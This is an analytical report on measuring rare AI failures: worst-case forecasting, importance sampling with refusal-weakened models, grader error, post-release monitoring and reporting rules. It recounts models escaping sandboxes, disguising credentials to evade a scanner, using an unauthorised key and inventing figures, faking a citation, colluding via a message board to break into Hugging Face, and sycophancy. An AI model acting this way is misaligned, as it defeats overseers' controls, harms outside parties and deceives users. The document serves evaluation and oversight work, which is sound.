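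A single sentence is a poor proxy for harmful help because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key word. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5. In cases where no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but a later prompt did, the method had predicted this 75% of the time. These results are encouraging, but 100 replies can't measure a probability much below 1%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the very rare failures for which a developer would most need a forecast. A reply can also contain the key word without being useful.

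The researchers also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They generated about 100,000 ordinary system prompts, such as instructions for a legal or medical assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely answer, forecasts of the worst case were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two options may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

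### Where the forecasts could fail

The forecasts depend on the assumption that test prompts and later prompts come from the same population. This was true in the experiments because the researchers randomly split a single collection of prompts. The fitted line can be used to predict failures among a larger number of similar prompts, but not among the new kinds that attackers and ordinary users come up with after release. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past use or a small trial release, but note that even a trial release won't reflect later changes.

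Even within one population, the forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the top 0.1% in the invented example had reached one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the top 0.001% would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. If they had reached one in 3,000, it would rise to nearly 7%. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this instability but doesn't remove it. The published method also gives no margin of error, and Jones and colleagues list adding one as a future improvement.

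Nobody has checked the method at the scale of a large public service. The longest forecasts covered 900 times as many prompts as the test, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion means extending the line a million-fold. The researchers expect the method to extrapolate well, but they couldn't afford to generate billions of prompts to see whether the line stays straight.

The number n includes only prompts of the tested kind, which may be a tiny share of all use. If one message in 10,000 asks about a dangerous substance, 100,000 such prompts correspond to a billion messages in total.

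### Weighted sampling

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because drawing enough replies to measure a tiny elicitation probability costs too much. They suggested importance sampling as a cheaper way, and Angell and colleagues later developed it for this purpose. The idea is to draw replies from an altered model that misbehaves often, then give each reply a weight that corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing reply x and q(x) is the altered model's, the estimate from k replies is

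[h(x₁)·p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ)·p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)] / k

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 times, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each harmful reply from the altered model gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the original model's true rate. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time.

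The altered model may tend to produce harmful replies that the original would almost never write. Most of the weights are then close to zero and a few are huge, so the estimate varies widely between samples. Angell and colleagues therefore change the model as little as they can. They find the direction in its internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and partly remove it, which weakens refusals. They also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and switch to the original after the opening tokens. They set the strength of each adjustment with an automatic search on a tenth of the questions.

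The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in two of the models. The reduction in replies was largest for the rarest failures.

The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary replies per question and left out questions where none was harmful. By the rule of three, finding no harmful replies in 10,000 shows only that the probability of one is below about 0.03%. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, down to five in a trillion for one question to Phi-4, which is too small for ordinary sampling to test.

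Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability was 0.02% in the original wording and 45% in the most effective of the 25 rewordings. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed most of the increase. With 100 replies per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original questions and 61% of the reworded ones. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond when someone words the same request differently.

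Angell and colleagues measured 30% of the reworded questions and used the results to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. If F is the share of measured prompts whose probability stays below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. The forecasts were accurate, but the task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted because the unmeasured set was little more than twice the size of the measured one. If the researchers divided individual prompts at random, both sets also contained rewordings of the same questions.

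Weighted sampling requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own models, but an outside auditor usually can't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from small models that don't reason before answering. They explain how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations, but haven't yet tried this.

Using an altered model also works only if that model produces the failure at all. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for a way around this problem, using tiny models and random strings of text. They tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, and they obtained the true rates from about four billion runs.

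One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then weighted the results to correct for the search. Another recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the activity that would produce the token, without needing an input that produced it. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each recording into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 recordings into about four billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and searching did better overall. But searching fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour, as with the secret triggers in *Sleeper Agents*. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation for that reason, although their experiments are far simpler than tests on a full-sized model with a hidden fault.

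### What an audit of real conversations can rule out

Jones and colleagues suggest also using their method after release, to forecast how much longer a model can run at low risk. A developer can only do this for failures it already knows to look for. To find new kinds, someone has to search real conversations, and the search can only rule out failures common enough that they would probably appear in the number of conversations searched.

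Williams and colleagues calculated this limit for the audit of GPT-5.4 that accompanied their deployment simulation. They had about 700,000 replies from real use. They assumed that the audit would recognise any new kind of misalignment that appeared at least ten times. The chance that a failure with true rate r appears fewer than ten times in N replies comes from the binomial distribution:

P(fewer than 10) = the sum, for k from 0 to 9, of C(N, k)·rᵏ·(1 − r)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

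Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k replies are failures. The table gives the result for three rates.

| True rate per 100,000 replies | Expected sightings in 700,000 | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 10 | 46% |
| 2.14 | 15 | 7% |
| 2.86 | 20 | 0.5% |

A failure that appears ten times on average will appear fewer than ten times in almost half of tests. Williams and colleagues wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any new kind of failure and allowed for up to ten kinds, so the chance of missing each one could be at most 0.5%. This gives the threshold of 2.86 per 100,000, or about 0.003%. The audit found no new kind of misalignment, which on these assumptions rules out new kinds above that rate.

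The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.43 per 100,000 if a single sighting had been enough and there had been only one kind to find. The stricter requirements raise that limit almost sevenfold. They are sensible, because an auditor could easily dismiss a single strange reply as a fluke.

A rate of 0.003% is low for one user, but across a large service, a failure just below the threshold would occur nearly 29,000 times in every billion replies. Some failures that OpenAI already tracks are even rarer. Graders found extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies, so 700,000 replies would contain five or six cases on average, and an audit that needed ten would usually miss the problem. With a smaller sample of 200,000 replies, the same requirements raise the threshold to about 10 per 100,000.

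The weakest assumption is that the auditor recognises every new kind of failure that appears ten times. If the auditor notices each instance only half the time, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. The auditor will miss a deception that looks normal, however many conversations are reviewed.

### When the grader makes more errors than the model

For failures this rare, even a good grader can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies. The grader catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable replies (its false-alarm rate).

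| In 100,000 replies | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 9 |
| Acceptable replies | 99,990 | about 100 |
| All | 100,000 | about 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged replies are failures, and the measured rate is almost eleven times the true one. The false alarms also make improvement hard to detect. If better safety training halves the true rate to 5 per 100,000, the number of flags drops only from about 109 to 104. A new model that fails just as often, but whose writing style causes 5% fewer false alarms, would appear to have improved by the same amount.

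In principle, a developer can correct the measured rate. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and r the true failure rate, the flagged share q is

q = s·r + f·(1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 10 per 100,000.

The correction needs an extremely accurate value for f, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% but the developer uses 0.09%, the corrected failure rate comes out at 21 per 100,000 instead of 10. If the developer uses 0.11%, the corrected rate is below zero. To estimate f accurately enough for the corrected rate to be within 5 per 100,000 of the true failure rate, the developer would need people to label about 1.5 million acceptable replies.

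OpenAI's graders must have a much lower false-alarm rate than this in at least some categories. In real use of GPT-5.4, they flagged only 3.7 of every 100,000 replies for self-harm. Every false alarm is also a flag, so the false-alarm rate can hardly be above about 4 per 100,000, around 25 times lower than in the example. But the flags alone can't show how many of those 3.7 were real failures, or how many failures the graders missed.

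The same reasoning applies to the experiment in which Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 replies per question. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of the questions, even if none of the replies were harmful. False alarms were probably rarer than that, because only 17.9% of the questions had a flagged reply from Olmo-3-7B. Even if all of Olmo's flags were mistakes, a false-alarm rate of about two in 100,000, spread evenly across the questions, would explain that figure. False alarms therefore couldn't account for most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% unless the grader misreads Llama's refusals much more often than Olmo's.

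Having people check the flagged replies is usually more practical than measuring the false-alarm rate. In the example, reviewers would read 109 replies per 100,000 and confirm 9 failures. Dividing 9 by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true rate of 10 per 100,000. The sensitivity is harder to measure, because only about one in 100,000 unflagged replies is a missed failure, and nobody can read enough of them to find many. Developers can instead test the grader on known failures, but somebody has already spotted those, so the grader will probably catch a larger share of them than of the failures in real use.

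## How long to watch after release: OpenAI's long-running model

Some failures are missing from the evidence because they haven't happened yet. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had misbehaved in internal use in ways its tests had not revealed. The company paused staff access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. As part of its evidence that the repair worked, OpenAI said it had seen no serious problems for several weeks. How reassuring this is depends largely on how much staff used the model in those weeks and how often it had failed before the pause, neither of which OpenAI published.

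### The incidents and the repair

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work unattended for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

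In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the task's public rules, which called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted them there. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and told the user why.

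A tester who stopped every run after 30 minutes would have recorded the GitHub run as harmless. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so their testers would have had little reason to wait longer.

After pausing access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Safeguards that check one action at a time can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together do something the user would never have approved.

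OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The company says that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, but it gave no figures. Some late failures may come from losing track of a rule, much as safeguards weaken within a long chat. Forgetting can't explain the disguised credential, because the model took the scanner into account and deliberately evaded it.

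### Tests made from incidents

A developer can turn an incident into a test by restoring the files, tools and instructions as they were before the failure and running the model again. Such tests are as long and messy as real work, which is hard to achieve with invented tests. OpenAI reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. That would make them much more valuable than tests whose scores have no known connection with behaviour in use, but OpenAI published neither the test scores nor the failure rates in use.

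Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it could do anything. A grader who judged the attempt instead of the outcome might have rated it more serious.

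A replay can show whether the repaired system handles situations in which the old one failed, but not how it would handle situations that haven't come up yet. It can also make a repair look better than it is, just as a test built from an older model's failures favours the newer model. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, partly because of chance and partly because the company can't reconstruct the environment perfectly. Some failures would therefore disappear without any repair, and replaying the old system as well would show how many.

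### Three weeks without a serious failure

On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards since redeployment began several weeks ago". Statisticians call this a censored observation, because the watching ended before the event occurred. It shows only that the time to the first serious failure is longer than the time watched, so a failure could still happen later.

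If failures occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in a given time is

P(no failure) = exp(−rate × time)

The formula comes from dividing the time into n short intervals. The chance of no failure in any of them is (1 − rate × time / n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rate × time) as the intervals get shorter. A failure expected once in 50 days has a rate of 0.02 per day. Over 21 days the exponent is −0.42, so the chance of seeing no failure is about 66%.

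| Failure expected once in | Unseen after 7 days | Unseen after 21 days | Unseen after 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 50 days | 87% | 66% | 5% |
| 365 days | 98% | 94% | 66% |

The rule of three also applies to time. If "several weeks" means 21 days, the 95% upper limit is about 3/21 failures per day, so OpenAI's statement is compatible with an average of one serious failure a week.

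The statement would still be strong evidence of improvement if the model had failed often enough before the pause. If it had seriously circumvented safeguards once every three days on average, the chance of 21 days without an incident, assuming no improvement, would be exp(−7), or about 0.1%. At once every 50 days, three weeks without an incident would be likely even if the repair had no effect.

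OpenAI also adjusted the safeguards during those weeks. They were deliberately conservative at first and now interrupt users less often, so the current settings have been in use for less time than the redeployed model. Because the monitor can stop a session before anything serious happens, the lack of serious incidents is evidence about the model and its safeguards together, and much weaker evidence about whether the new training has held up.

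### Counting use instead of days

When the amount of use changes, exposure (the number of sessions, messages or hours observed) is a better measure than calendar time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff run 200 long sessions a week with a restored model and see no serious failures in three weeks. Those 600 sessions give an upper limit of 0.5% on the rate of serious failures per session. If the developer then opens the model to customers who run 20,000 sessions a week, a rate at that limit would mean 100 serious failures a week. Customers would also reach 600 sessions in about five hours.

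For long-running models, even counting hours can mislead, because the failure rate may rise within a session. Suppose the rate starts at zero and climbs steadily, reaching 0.0002 failures per hour after one hour and 0.02 after 100. A hundred one-hour sessions then have about a 1% chance of containing a failure, while one 100-hour session has a 63% chance, although the total time is the same. A developer who watched mainly short sessions would have almost no evidence about the long sessions it built the model for. A useful report would give the number of sessions at each length.

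### What the Hugging Face attack adds

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on the same day it linked its agents to an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in a sandbox without direct internet access. They found ways out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly to work out how to cheat on the test.

The attack came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July. It said it had deliberately left the long-running model's new safeguards off during the test, but did not say whether that model took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats the GitHub escape as a separate incident.

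OpenAI's technical report on the attack makes it possible to compare when the trouble began with when the company understood it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace suspicious activity to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
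| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the store, and start repairs |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert that led to the discovery. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the agents' message board or understand the significance of their communication. A quiet period is only informative if somebody would have noticed a failure. If d is the share of failures that the developer notices, the chance of observing none is

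P(none observed) = exp(−d × rate × time)

If a failure is expected once in 50 days, the chance of seeing none in 21 days is 66% when every failure is noticed and 81% when only half are. Detection was probably better for the restored long-running model, which had a monitor built for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack.

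OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate again concerns a known failure, and OpenAI had also used findings from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store and blocked the route agents had used to take control of it. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the new version failed, but less than two days after it came online, agents reached the internet through a different weakness. Replaying the original break-in would have shown that the repair worked, but it would not have revealed this weakness. The model that did most of the damage had also trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available, and rebuilding the store did not change what it had learned.

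We can't infer from the attack how often OpenAI's products misbehave, because OpenAI had turned off the classifiers and other safeguards that protect its products in order to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, using a production set-up and system prompt could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. But the attack did real harm during a test of a model that was never going to be released. A follow-up period that starts at release would miss such cases.

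The amount and kind of work mattered more than the number of days. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. Many agents were also stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Watching models do solvable tasks for a year might have revealed little of this behaviour.

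The failures were also far from independent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. More than 50 joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 eventually took part, and some 700 joined the attack. One agent's discovery raised the chance that others would misbehave, so a failure rate calculated from the quiet days before it would have been useless as a forecast.

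METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. Its counts therefore measure how one attack spread and can't be used to estimate how often such attacks begin.

METR has since called on developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A tester who knows the cause can do more than replay the incident. For example, if agents cheat when a task is impossible, the tester can write impossible tasks in accounting or biology and see whether agents cheat on those too.

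In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. By late August it was slowly resuming some research under new controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began to require monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing with tools. Monitoring now starts well before release, which would have been early enough to catch the first notes in May.

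### A fault that more time would not have revealed

Longer observation doesn't help if the tests don't measure the right behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later explained that its usual tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

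A trial ten times as long would have given a more precise estimate of how much users liked the model, but it would not have shown whether they liked it for being useful or for agreeing with them. Because d in the formula above was close to zero, the chance of observing no failure would have stayed close to 100% however long the trial lasted. After release, the fault was obvious almost at once because it was common and a great many people were looking.

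Anyone who saw the long-running model post to a forbidden site would have recognised a failure, but the failure could occur only in a long run where the model met a particular obstacle. Adding a sycophancy test would have helped with GPT-4o, while the long-running model needed to be tested in longer runs and more realistic settings.

### Why failures come late

Some failures are possible from the first day but are rare enough to appear only after extended use. Longer monitoring will eventually catch these. Other late failures become possible only after something has changed.

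New uses are one reason a model's behavior can change after release. Monitoring how OpenAI's staff use the long-running model for a year would reveal more about how it handles research and programming, but little about how it handles customers' accounts or medical records. Monitoring has to include the new users, and expanding access gradually is one way to do this before there are many of them.

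After a developer connects a new tool or rewrites the system prompt, any earlier period without observed problems is evidence only about the old system. The hundredfold difference between OpenAI's research and production set-ups suggests how much such changes can matter, at least in an extreme test. The developer should restart counting exposure after each important change. Combining six months of use under five different system prompts would make the evidence for the current one look much stronger than it is.

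Some products store notes about a user and give them to the model in later conversations, so the model's input keeps changing even if its weights and system prompt do not. The relevant time is then how long each person has used the product. If most users joined last week, a year of observation may include few conversations that draw on a year of memory. Longer monitoring will catch failures caused by accumulated memory only if it follows the same users.

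A model that learns during use would be even harder to monitor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that today's tests rely on the weights staying fixed between updates. Its hypothetical example is a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Most users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns that objections usually justify compliance, and its refusals weaken even though no one has attacked it.

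A developer can delete a harmful note from a model's memory, but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern the model has learned from its weights. Repeating the safety tests regularly would help, though the model might also learn from the tests and get better at passing them. The initiative suggests also checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking them as a model learns.

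This argument rests on a hypothetical example rather than a measurement. It fits the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, though Plaut's experiments suggest that safe behaviour sometimes survives further training largely intact. The initiative itself wrote in January 2026 that this kind of learning had not reached frontier models at scale.

If it does, a low failure rate at the start will be weaker evidence of a low rate later. A failure rate that doubles every month is 64 times as high after six months, so three weeks without failures at the beginning would be almost no evidence about the end of the year. Longer observation would reveal the rise only if the developer compared recent failure rates with earlier ones, because an average over the whole period would hide much of it.

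OpenAI's published follow-up periods are much shorter than this. For GPT-5.4, the window from day 7 to day 21 after release was ample for finding common failures in chat, but too short for finding those that depend on months of memory or on tools added later. For the long-running model, OpenAI says only "several weeks" and gives no dates or number of sessions.

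## What a report of success should contain: standards, laws and proposals

OpenAI could have made its statement about the long-running model much easier to check by adding the number of sessions, their lengths and the failure rate before the pause. The rules for advanced models in the EU, California, New York and Illinois don't require a developer to publish such numbers. The EU's rules come closest, but developers send the detailed results to a regulator and publish a summary at most.

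### What the laws require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

A company that has signed the code reports to the EU's AI Office before releasing such a model. The report has to include every test result relevant to the model's systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also has to explain how the company ran and scored the tests, how scores differ between versions and settings, and what the company assumes about how people will use the model.

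The company must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random choice stops the company from showing only its best examples, but five are far too few to estimate a failure rate. If none of the five contained a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 45%.

The code requires tests whose results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A company can show this by documenting how the test setting differs from real use. The code is less strict about uncertainty. Its glossary lists large samples, significance tests, agreement between human graders and keeping test data out of training as examples of good method, so a company could satisfy the code without reporting any confidence intervals.

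The code is strongest on follow-up. A company must monitor its model from release until retirement, and update its report if new training, tools or uses undermine the original conclusions. If the company makes such a change itself, it must update the report before putting the changed model on the market. It must also send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But the code doesn't specify how much use the company must monitor, or require it to report a failure rate in use.

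CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But the company shares most of the detail only with the AI Office, and publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The American state laws require much less. When large developers release a model, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside testers were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't mention test populations, sample sizes or uncertainty. A bare claim of "failures cut by 95%" could pass as a summary of results, unless it was materially misleading, which the law forbids.

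The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, requires almost the same summaries as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both laws define such incidents narrowly. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. Honeypot results therefore don't count. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only under this clause, unless it led to injuries or enormous damage.

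Illinois has added an audit requirement in a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, calls the law the first in the United States to require annual compliance audits by an independent third party. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028, and auditors get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents.

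The auditors check compliance, and the law does not require them to repeat any safety test. But the section they audit also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could compare a published summary with the full results and object if the summary left out tests that went badly. The usefulness of the audits will depend a great deal on whether auditors interpret their task that way.

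| | Test population | Uncertainty | After release | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Description of the tests and of assumptions about use | Suggested as good method | Monitoring, updated reports, incident reports | Summary, where necessary |
| California | Not specified | Not specified | Incident reports | Summaries |
| New York | Not specified | Not specified | Incident reports | Summaries |
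| Illinois | Not specified | Not specified | Incident reports, annual audits | Summaries and a redacted audit report |

All four sets of rules concentrate on very large harms. Flattery, invented search results and most bad replies to people in distress would fall outside the state laws, however common they were.

### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards are more detailed about how to report a test. STREAM, a 2025 standard, covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under STREAM, a report should include the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. If a model did the grading, the report should also include how closely its grades matched those given by people. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST issued draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. The draft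 also recommends measuring uncertainty and limiting claims to what the benchmark can support.

If OpenAI had followed either document, it would have answered many of the questions that its "improved by 50%" claim left open. But both documents concern the quality of a test, and a perfectly reported test can still use the wrong population. Singapore AISI (2026) notes in its guide to automated evaluations that automatic grading offers scale and consistency. A grader can also be consistently wrong, so its agreement with people matters.

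*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2% of tests with its safeguards on. If the rate without them is 3%, the model is either unable or disinclined to help, and the safeguards add little. If the rate without them is 80%, the safeguards are preventing nearly all of the dangerous help, and anyone who removes them has a dangerous model. The paper also calls for giving government institutes access to the version without safeguards.

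Two measurements aren't quite enough to judge safety training, because "safeguards" can mean both the training and the separate filters around the model. A developer would need to measure the model before safety training, after it, and with the filters on. Otherwise a better filter could make the training look more successful than it was.

Follow-up is rarer in voluntary reporting. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results, is a partial exception. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, system cards give safety metrics at launch, while OpenAI updates the hub periodically. Periodic updates help if a model changes after launch, but repeating the same tests can't reveal failures that the tests don't cover.

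### What a list of incidents can show

In September 2026, OpenAI began to publish individual failures as well, following what it calls the wiki incident, in which its agents had written to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks. OpenAI then acknowledged that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*).

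OpenAI's first reports under its new framework described six cases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. In one, a model looking for earnings figures in a Californian county used an exposed access key without permission. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up. In another, an agent had correctly listed the lakes above a certain size but couldn't provide the web citation the task required, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that.

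Such reports are useful because a single confirmed case proves that a failure is possible, and its details can show how the failure happened. The lake case, for instance, shows that a grader has to check who wrote a cited page as well as whether the page exists. Other developers can look for the same trick in their own models.

Six cases can't show how often models do these things. The number of published incidents depends on four quantities:

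published incidents = exposure × failure rate × share noticed × share published

Six published cases could come from ten thousand agent runs or from ten million. Even if OpenAI had noticed and published every failure, the failure rate would be 60 per 100,000 runs if there were ten thousand runs, and 0.06 per 100,000 if there were ten million.

A growing list of published incidents doesn't prove that models are getting worse. If a company published 6 incidents one year and 12 the next, while use tripled and the company detected and published the same share of failures, its failure rate would have fallen by a third. The list would also grow if the company improved its monitoring or became more candid. A regulator who punished companies simply for having long lists would discourage better monitoring and candor.

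The number of failures also depends on the unit of counting. The wiki episode could be counted as one incident, as 17,000 posts or as however many agents took part. The EU code lets companies combine several similar serious incidents in one report, which makes sense for investigators but means that the number of reports isn't the number of failures.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, acknowledges that even a complete log of alarms would not include every failure. How a company finds its cases also affects any rate it calculates from them. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour, so a rate based on those conversations would overstate how often violations occur in ordinary use.

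### The comparison with clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades. Many medical journals require authors to follow CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials. The checklist covers how researchers recruited patients, whom they excluded, how many dropped out, how many they included in the analysis and how long follow-up lasted. A diagram usually shows the numbers at each stage.

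A report of success should say which users its data leave out, just as a doctor with an 80-year-old patient needs to know if a heart drug's trial excluded everyone over 75. OpenAI's forecasts for the GPT-5 series left out business customers and users who don't share their data, and readers could allow for this only because Williams and colleagues disclosed it.

Reporting how many test runs produced no usable result would help just as much. Suppose a developer starts 1,000 runs, of which 120 crash and 80 get no valid label from the grader. If it finds 8 failures in the remaining 800, it can report a failure rate of 1%. But if every missing run had been a failure, the rate would be 20.8%. The true rate is probably much closer to 1%, unless the same behaviour that makes a run a failure also tends to crash it. Readers can only consider that possibility if the report mentions the 200 missing runs.

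The comparison with drug trials is limited because a developer may change a model's training, instructions or tools every few weeks. A test result for a model therefore needs a version number and may soon be out of date, whereas a drug trial's result can remain useful for decades because the drug stays chemically the same.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which a drug can't do. Researchers in drug trials hide from patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because patients' expectations can affect the outcome. But medicine has no standard remedy for a treatment that itself responds to being tested.

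A thousand runs of one model are also less independent than a thousand patients, because they share the same weights and may share the same hidden fault. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can also pass discoveries to one another. Developers do have the advantage that they can test an old and a new model on exactly the same conversation, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

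### A reporting list

The table combines the useful parts of these rules and standards with the problems found in the earlier cases.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Where the test tasks came from, how the developer chose them and how often such tasks occur in use | Tasks chosen because an older model failed on them favour the new one |
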